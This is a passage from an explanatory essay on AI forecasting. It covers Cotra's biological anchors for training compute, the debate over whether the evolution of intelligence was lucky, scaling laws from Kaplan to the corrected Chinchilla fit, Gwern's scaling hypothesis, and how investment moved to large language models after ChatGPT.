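With a horizon of about half a minute the median falls to 10^31, and with one of about a year it rises to 10^38.

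**The genome anchor** also uses a long horizon, but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. It assumes that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than every possible wiring of a brain. A model with far fewer parameters needs far fewer training examples, and the median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a compact network, and applied the idea to mice, whose genome is about the same size. If the idea were right, a model that learned new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train. Researchers had tried to build such models without success.

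**The evolution anchor** is an estimate of the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perhaps perform 10^4 FLOP a second, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP a second. Over 10^16 seconds, or hundreds of millions of years, that adds up to 10^41 FLOP.

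Cotra considered the medium-horizon version most likely, at 30 percent. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent, partly because she thought somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little compute. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have paid for a run hundreds of times larger. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27, which raised the lifetime median to 10^28.

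This step assumes that companies would have recognized the opportunity and paid for it. The impatience of the investors who met in Prague in 2018 is a good reason to doubt that. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted that few organizations would change their research plans even after GPT-3, which had cost only about $5 million to train. If claim B held in 2020, the absence of a $100 million success was weak evidence about what $100 million could buy, and Cotra's discount was too large.

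### From compute to dates

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by estimating when somebody could afford them. Chips get cheaper, companies spend more on their largest training run, and better algorithms reduce the compute required. If the three trends together multiply "effective compute" by g each year, the wait is:

years = log(compute required ÷ compute of the largest run today) ÷ log(g)

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so in 2020 the medium-horizon anchor was 10^11 times larger. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 20 years, until 2040. Cotra's full model gave later dates because it allowed spending to level off at a small share of the economy and gave some weight to the anchors that required more compute. According to Alexander's earlier essay *Biological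 Anchors* (2022), the model put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Effective compute has grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Alexander cites. In the simple calculation, this shortens the wait to less than 11 years and moves the date to 2031. Most of the difference from Cotra's estimate comes from algorithms. She relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She suspected that progress on such a narrow task overstated progress toward transformative AI, so she assumed a factor of about 1.3. Epoch estimates a factor of 3 a year for leading models, and the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report is equivalent to about 2.5 a year.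 Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least, and by 2022 she had moved her median earlier, to 2040.

### Was evolution lucky?

Cotra thought it 90 percent likely that the compute of the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with the same amount of compute should be able to produce it too. Moravec and Chalmers had used versions of this argument to show that human-level AI is feasible.

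Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) pointed out a selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence would still live on a planet where it happened, so the fact that we evolved can't show by itself that evolving us was easy. If it was extremely hard, a computer that repeated the Earth's history would almost certainly end up without intelligence. The evolution anchor would then have to include the compute needed to simulate all the planets where intelligence never evolved.

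How much this matters depends partly on an unsettled problem in probability. According to the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers, so anyone who accepts the assumption can be nearly certain that evolving intelligence isn't extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people object to settling a question about biology with so little biological evidence. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. All observers see that intelligence evolved on their planet, so people who reason this way need evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee they will see.

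Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants nevertheless developed memory and tool use in lineages separate from ours. Any intelligent observers would find at least one intelligent lineage on their planet, their own, but they wouldn't necessarily find several clever ones, so these animals are good evidence that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals is not extraordinarily hard. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after, because nervous systems themselves may have needed great luck and no other lineage is known to have reached human level.

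Timing provides more evidence. Suppose human intelligence required n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they fall roughly at random within the habitable period. The chance that the last one comes before a fraction f of the period has passed is then:

f^n

The Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, so intelligence evolved here about 80 percent of the way through. If that took seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of the planets where intelligence evolved in time would have finished as early as ours. With a hundred steps, almost none would. More than one hard step is also very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This timing is evidence against theories on which evolution needed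 hundreds of lucky accidents, but a handful of hard steps could still make intelligence astronomically rare, since there is no limit to how improbable each step can be.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the compute needed to repeat evolution. Doing it in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP a second, depending mostly on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs. That is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, and Cotra's 10^41 is near the lower end. Engineers could greatly reduce the compute needed by selecting directly for intelligence, whereas natural selection also worked on traits like resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no way to tell which. However, neither estimate includes the compute needed to simulate a world for the creatures to live in.

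Cotra's better argument is that, at least for some skills, existing methods are enormously more efficient than evolution. By her figures, training AlphaStar to play StarCraft at an expert level took less compute in total than the world's nervous systems used in one second. This argument doesn't depend on how often intelligence evolves.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec in 1988, Yudkowsky argued that we can learn very little from such estimates about when human-level AI will arrive. The compute that a task needs depends on the method, and a new idea can reduce it by many orders of magnitude. We can't predict from facts about the brain when someone will have that idea. Yudkowsky thought that Moravec's date had been too early because his estimate covered the compute needed to run a brain but not to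 train one. Cotra included training, but Yudkowsky expected her dates to be too late, since researchers would probably find a better approach long before the 2050s.

Defenders of the anchors replied that Cotra had deliberately estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, so her figures were closer to an upper limit. Yudkowsky answered that, if so, a median of about 2050 was too late and should not be used as a forecast.

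In 2026, Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky had been right about the direction but for the wrong reason. No new approach had replaced neural networks, and AI had improved through larger data centers and steady gains in efficiency, much as Cotra's framework implied. That conclusion is fair, but the framework's largest error supports part of Yudkowsky's case. The framework underestimated how fast people improve their methods, which can't be estimated from biology. Over ten years, efficiency gains of 3 times a year instead of 1.3 lower the compute required by an additional factor of about 4,000.

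### Which anchors have been passed

The table's last column gives each anchor's median compute as a multiple of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's key findings.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Cotra's probability | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 6 million |
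| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 200 trillion |
| More than evolution | – | 10% | – |

Grok 4's training used 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, but that raw compute is below all of these medians. However, the medians assume 2020 methods, and Grok 4 came out in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year in between, its training was worth about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, well above the lifetime anchor's median. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year, which has much less support, it was worth only 2 × 10^27 FLOP, below that median.

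Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. If the largest training run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it now uses about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Counting algorithmic gains through the end of 2026, that would be equivalent to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to the short-horizon median.

Passing the lifetime median has not brought transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which involves the world economy growing by about 30 percent a year instead of 3. This counts against the lifetime anchor but does not refute it, because Cotra gave even odds that more compute than the median would be necessary. Economies also take time to make use of a new technology.

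The short-horizon anchor has gained support. It assumes that skills learned from quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, carry over to much longer tasks. Alexander argues that a horizon of seconds is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are working through those that take hours. However, Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, and a model can be useful on tasks far longer than its examples. Systems that learned mainly by predicting text can now do hours of work, as we would expect if the short-horizon anchor were right, though newer models also train on longer tasks.

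A model could transform the economy without human-level learning, so none of this settles whether enough compute yields it. Only the long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors treat efficient learning as an ability that training itself must produce. The genome anchor requires the least compute of the three, but even with generous credit for better algorithms, it is still hundreds of times beyond the largest training run that recent growth would suggest. Yet a person learns to adult level on about 10^24 FLOP, so Grok 4's training compute would have been ample for a method as good as the brain's. The amount of compute a brain uses doesn't show whether scaling up neural networks can make them learn that efficiently.

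## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws and what they predict

In 2017 researchers began to measure carefully how fast neural networks improve as they grow. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve, which they could extend to models much larger than those they had trained.

### Measuring a scaling law

The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is one half, the loss is 0.69 in units called nats. With logarithms to base 2 the same loss is 1 bit, so a nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers average this over a large sample of text that they kept out of training. To find a scaling law, they then:

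1. train many models of the same general design, varying the size, data or compute over a range of thousands or millions;
2. measure the loss of each model on the same held-out text;
3. plot loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, so that equal distances mean equal multiples;
4. fit a line through the best result at each amount of compute.

If the points lie on a straight line, the loss follows a power law:

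L = k × C^(−a)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log k − a × log C, so the exponent a is the steepness of the line. When a is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran the broadest early test, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). To vary the amount of data, they cut each task's training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time. The last column below is calculated from their exponents.

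| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing pictures (first guess) | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first three count mistakes and the last two measure loss, but every exponent is well below the 0.5 or 1 that most theories predicted. Changing a network's design moved the line up or down but did not change its slope. For example, two quite different kinds of network had almost identical exponents for predicting words. This fits Sutton's view that clever design matters less in the long run than methods that can use more compute. The result is less encouraging for sample efficiency, since none of the designs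 learned faster from additional data.

Hestness and colleagues expected a full curve to have three parts. With very little data, a model can only guess. With more data, its error falls as a power law. Eventually the curve flattens as the error approaches a minimum that no amount of data can remove. They had seen this flattening only in toy problems.

### From small Transformers to GPT-3

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, applied the method to the Transformer. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages. They found three power laws:

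- The loss falls as N^(−0.076) when only the number of parameters N limits it.
- It falls as D^(−0.095) when only the number of training tokens D limits it.
- With compute as the limit, and the best choice of model size, it falls as C^(−0.050).

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss, even when the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40. Design did matter for later tokens in a passage, where an older kind of network fell behind the Transformer after matching it on the first ones.

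Kaplan and colleagues concluded that ten times the compute should go toward a model more than five times larger, trained on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this seems to contradict their exponents, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size. But a bigger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so much of the extra compute could go into making the model larger.

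They also calculated where their laws would have to fail. Data grew so slowly under this recipe that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions met at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the model size and data could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They suggested that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text really is.

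OpenAI went on to train GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues describe eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each of which trained on 300 billion tokens. Their fitted line is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. One of these is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. The line continued for two orders of magnitude beyond the earlier study with little or no bend.

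GPT-3's performance on new tasks was the larger surprise. Brown and colleagues described a task in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and left the parameters unchanged. In one test, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. With examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 got 86 percent right, against a previous record of 68. The same format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points over a prompt without examples, but it lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 percent. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion among researchers, who found it remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone.

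GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another. A bug had also left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much, but Brown and colleagues found that the leftover material made little difference to most scores. They left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples in its prompt or just recognized one it had met in training. The question matters here because only learning a new task would be a step toward human-level learning.

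### Chinchilla and the irreducible loss

Two years later DeepMind revised the estimate of how to split compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotting loss against size gave a valley-shaped curve for each budget, with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. Each method showed that size and data should grow about equally, so ten times the compute should go into a model roughly three times larger, trained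 on roughly three times as much data.

Much of the disagreement with the earlier study came from its training schedule. A training program makes smaller adjustments as a run goes on, and the final loss is lowest when the adjustments stop shrinking just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. By the new estimate, GPT-3 should have had more than ten times as many training tokens.

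Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the new recipe by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

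The formula from their third method is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model with unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The earlier power laws have no minimum like E, so if we extend them far enough, they wrongly predict a loss of nearly zero.

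The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original team had rounded its constants too much. One of the lead researchers confirmed that the team's fitting program had also stopped early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The last two rows below give the loss each version of the formula predicts.

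| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Loss for 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the corrected constants, the calculation for a model of Chinchilla's size is:

1. The cost of limited size is 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478 = 0.082.
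2. The cost of limited data is 2,085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.075.
3. Adding the irreducible loss gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats.

With a hundred times the compute, a model can have ten times the parameters and train on ten times the data. Its loss would fall to 1.886, with 0.037 due to the limited number of parameters and 0.032 to the limited amount of data. That training run would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what Grok 4 used.

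So a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 4.4 percent, and the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9 percent to 15.2 percent. But these small gains multiply over a long text, so the larger model would give a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^38 times higher. The gain also looks much larger if we leave out the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. The extra compute removes more than half of the rest.

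The correction did not change the main advice. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The estimate of the irreducible loss is less certain, because it depends on both the form of the equation and the data. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws in a formula that usually extrapolates more accurately than Chinchilla's.

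The corrected formula also gives an estimate of how far size alone could improve sample efficiency. If the model were infinitely large, the second term would disappear, and the model would reach Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, only seven times fewer. By Cotra's comparison, in which GPT-3's 300 billion tokens were about a hundred lifetimes of text, 190 billion tokens is still about sixty lifetimes. This estimate stretches the formula far beyond the models behind it and assumes the training methods of 2022. But it is evidence that enlarging those models would not, by itself, have made them learn language from as little text as a person does.

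### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* made the best-known case that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need no further inventions, because larger networks will develop more sophisticated behavior as the easiest way to do well on many different problems.

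The argument follows a model through its training. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Once it has learned how common each letter is, it needs about 5 bits, and once it has learned to spell, it needs 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, the remaining errors involve things like who is still alive in a story, or whether ice cream in a freezer melts. Gwern's numbers are illustrative, but they show why the last improvements might require reasoning, since by then the model has used up the easier ways to lower its loss.

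A small model with little data can memorize sums instead of learning to add, because thousands of sums take less space to store than a general procedure for addition. But a model can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough data the general procedure becomes the more compact way to predict the answers. Gwern thought GPT-3 had similarly learned to pick up new tasks from examples because its training text contained so many slightly different tasks.

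The essay compares GPT-3 with human performance, which it puts at about 0.7 bits per character. That is within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter. The essay argues that a model that predicted every piece of text as well as a person would have to understand what people understand.

Gwern's essay mistakenly says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 (perplexity is, in effect, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among). The 1.73 appears to be in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues used, since their compute law gives 1.76 for a run of GPT-3's size. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so GPT-3 lowered it by about 25 percent. The further 30 percent reduction that Gwern asked about would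 therefore be a bigger step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

A more serious problem is that, by a rough conversion, GPT-3 already predicted text better than people do on average, yet it failed at simple inferences that people find easy. The text that Kaplan and colleagues used had 4.3 characters per token, so the human figure of 0.7 bits per character is about 3 bits per token, or 2.1 nats. GPT-3's figure was lower, at 1.73 nats. The comparison isn't exact, because Shannon's volunteers guessed single letters in different text. Even so, matching the human average is evidently a poor test of human-level intelligence, because a model can make up for weak reasoning with an enormous knowledge of facts, names and phrases. Gwern's condition that the model do as well as people on every piece of text is much stricter, and no average can show whether a model meets it.

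Gwern had instead guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's, and calculated from the GPT-3 formula that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute. The formula has no lower limit on error, and the calculation applies it well below 1.7 nats, where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also explains why Gwern had not found the argument convincing before GPT-3. An approach can work in theory and be useless in practice, as with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Training might need more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Some abilities might need a completely different kind of network. Gwern dropped these doubts because GPT-3 worked. Its success was good evidence that the doubts had been too strong for a model of that size, but it could not show that they would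 be too strong for every larger model.

### Why loss does not settle ability

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all tokens, and a skill may affect very few of them. If a skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.0002 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random choices in a training run moves the loss by about 0.02, a hundred times as much. So two models can have the same measured loss even if only one has the skill.

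Timing is hard to predict as well. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like the sudden appearance of an ability. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of something similar in their paper, with the slogan "more is different". They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth but doesn't let anyone predict which technologies are coming.

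Gopher and Chinchilla show how much a small difference in loss can matter. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1 percent, but their average exam scores differed by 7.6 points. Chinchilla also had a few other improvements in training. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. In March 2022, its average score passed 63.4 percent, the level that a group of 73 forecasters had predicted the best model would reach by June 2023.

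The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in four premises:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the irreducible loss.
3. A model that had found every pattern in human text would have most human abilities.
4. Models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

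The post accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth. The argument would be important if a noticeable gain in intelligence took ten times the compute but irrelevant if it took 10^100 times, and the first three premises don't establish which is true. Enthusiasts relied on the observation that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2.

nost doubted even that. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had trained on examples of each task. Either the prompts were hiding much of what GPT-3 could do, or 500 times the size had added very little. There were good reasons to suspect the prompts. GPT-3 learned to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so it had no particular reason to give its best answer. Prompting could also exaggerate the benefit of size, because larger models are better at guessing what the tester wants as well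 as at the task itself.

Later evidence favored the first explanation. nost added a note that learning the best prompt from examples had made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size. Ordinary prompts had evidently understated what GPT-style models could do, although nost knew of no similar test on a model as large as GPT-3.

The post predicted that larger models would be very useful but weak at abstract reasoning, and not smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. That was wrong, since today's models can do hours of skilled technical work. But those models also learn through reinforcement learning, which the scaling laws of 2017 to 2022 don't cover. Their success shows that the skeptics underestimated neural networks, but not that a lower loss on ordinary text was enough.

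Gwern's predictions about particular abilities had mixed results. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 review with later notes, Gwern correctly expected rapid progress in video generation and mathematical proof. Gwern also expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by images designed to trick them, which was still unproven according to a 2025 note. Gwern predicted too that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience after training, would come naturally with scale. According to a later note, research still supported this, but nobody was yet using it in practice. People learn throughout their lives, so a model that can't do so lacks an important part of human-level learning, even if its loss is very low.

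## 2019 to 2025: why the money went to large language models

By the time GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, OpenAI had published its scaling laws, and several companies could easily have paid for a much larger training run. None of them reported one for more than a year, and most of the money arrived only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

### The overhang argument

In 2020 the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued that the world was probably in an "overhang". In an overhang, people have been able to build a powerful AI for some time but haven't, because nobody has realized it is possible. When somebody finally builds it, the AI is far more capable than everyone expected.

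Jones compared GPT-3 with industrial budgets. Its compute had cost about $5 million and its staff perhaps another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and the same amount on buildings and equipment. Spending $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger would have taken about 1 percent of their combined annual spending. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from paying off. *The Scaling Hypothesis* adds that IBM reputedly spent more than $5 million on the final version of Deep Blue in 1997, and that ITER, the international fusion reactor, has cost over 5,000 times as much as GPT-3.

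Jones also looked for obstacles other than money. GPT-3 had needed about 500 graphics chips for a year, or roughly 1 percent of what Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter, so a few companies scaling up a hundredfold could have used up the supply. Connecting that many chips was also a hard engineering problem. Because no patent protects a trained model, competition could drive the profit on it toward zero. Much of the benefit would then go to others, which is also why basic research is hard to fund. Jones didn't expect this to matter much while the models still had so much human work to take over.

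Jones therefore expected projects a hundred times larger within months. Jones was right that the money existed, but nine months later conceded that projects had fallen well short of that size and that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than it had seemed. DeepMind's Gopher, which came out a year and a half after GPT-3, took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the standard formula, only 1.6 times as much as GPT-3.

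### What the laboratories believed

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but the field lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. Gwern quotes this remark in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to explain why OpenAI had built GPT-3 and its richer rivals had not.

In Gwern's account, Google Brain, Google's main AI laboratory in California, was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. It did build some very large models, but mostly because it could expect to use them in products such as Google Translate. These models needed less computation than others of their size because only part of the network ran on each token.

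DeepMind expected general intelligence to need the right algorithms, which researchers would find one at a time, as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Gwern called this view the "weak scaling hypothesis". Compute helped them search, and once DeepMind had a method that scaled, such as AlphaZero, it spent freely. But it saw no reason to risk everything on one simple network, especially since Google's money gave it plenty of time.

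OpenAI had no such patron and a much smaller staff, so it could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach and had little to lose by betting on scale. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, the next-largest language model that used all its parameters on every input was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

Some of Gwern's readers objected that a company doesn't need a philosophy of intelligence to spend $5 million on a better product. They expected Google and other companies to make their models bigger as it became useful, and to be a few years behind at most. Gwern replied that companies often ignore an obvious improvement for years. Neural networks for recognizing images, for example, were delayed until a graduate student could train one, AlexNet, on two gaming cards.

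Gwern, an outsider, inferred these beliefs largely from what the laboratories published. First-hand accounts support the part about OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, recalled that before OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, some people there suspected that reinforcement learning was a dead end. They were surprised when existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale. So even OpenAI's conviction came partly from its own experiments. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an "age of research", in which people tried many things, and that scaling laws and GPT-3 then made everyone realize they should scale. That fits Gwern's timing, but Sutskever was at OpenAI, so his account is weak evidence of what Google's managers believed.

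Google's later actions fit both sides of the argument. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* notes that by the spring of 2022, DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority and had produced a series of large models, including Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Their delay of about two years was short for a large organization but long enough for OpenAI to take the lead.

### OpenAI raises money without a product

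OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Fortune (2019) gives two reasons this stopped working. OpenAI's corporate rivals often belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, so they didn't have to pay market rates for computing. And Elon Musk, the largest initial donor, reduced his commitment in early 2018 when he left the board.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and that it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who co-founded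 LinkedIn.

OpenAI was frank with investors about the risk. It had about 100 employees and no commercial products, and it hoped to build safe general AI first and then work out how to produce a long-term return. In a box at the top of the investors' paperwork, OpenAI warned that its mission came before their profits, even if they lost their whole stake.

The restructuring let OpenAI offer investors up to 100 times their money, but they still had to believe that the return would come fairly soon. An investor who requires 15 percent a year and expects to wait 20 years for a hundredfold return needs at least a 16 percent chance of success. If the wait is only 10 years, a 4 percent chance is enough.

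In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft (2019) described the deal as a partnership to build a computing platform for new AI technologies. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so much of what OpenAI spent on computing would come back to Microsoft. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but this would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license some of its early technologies, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them.

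The billion dollars was 200 times what GPT-3's training would cost, yet *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called it "merely petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need. These deals are a partial exception to claim B, the argument that few will pay for a system that earns nothing until it works. Microsoft paid for a very long project, but it also got a large cloud customer and technology it could sell before the project was finished.

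### ChatGPT changes the budgets

OpenAI had its first general-purpose product within a year. It gave selected outside developers access to GPT-3 from the summer of 2020 and began charging them that autumn. GPT-3 impressed software developers and many researchers, but it did not start the kind of race Jones had expected.

ChatGPT drew the money to large language models. It was a somewhat improved version of models that OpenAI already offered, with a web page that anyone could use. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular it would be. In January 2023, Microsoft announced that it would invest billions more in OpenAI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and concentrate on a competing language model, Gemini.

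This reaction contradicted several of Gwern's predictions. In 2020 Gwern thought an "arms race" unlikely, and wrote that DeepMind would not bet the company on a moonshot and that rivals would be too stubborn to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. In 2022 Gwern expected the biggest companies to keep their models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, because they were terrified of bad publicity. Gwern later called this forecast "the most important wrong prediction" in the 2022 review. Gwern had been much better at predicting what larger models could do than how executives would respond to public demand for them.

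Microsoft's AI revenue passed $10 billion in 2024, and OpenAI expected $3.7 billion that year, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*. Spending rose far more than revenue. Naked Capitalism's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) describes a steep rise in data center investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, even as a share of their sales. It also cites a JPMorgan Chase projection that the world will add 122 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2026 and 2030, at an estimated cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. At $1 trillion or more a year, this spending depends heavily on revenue that investors expect but companies have not yet earned.

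### A forecast and something to sell

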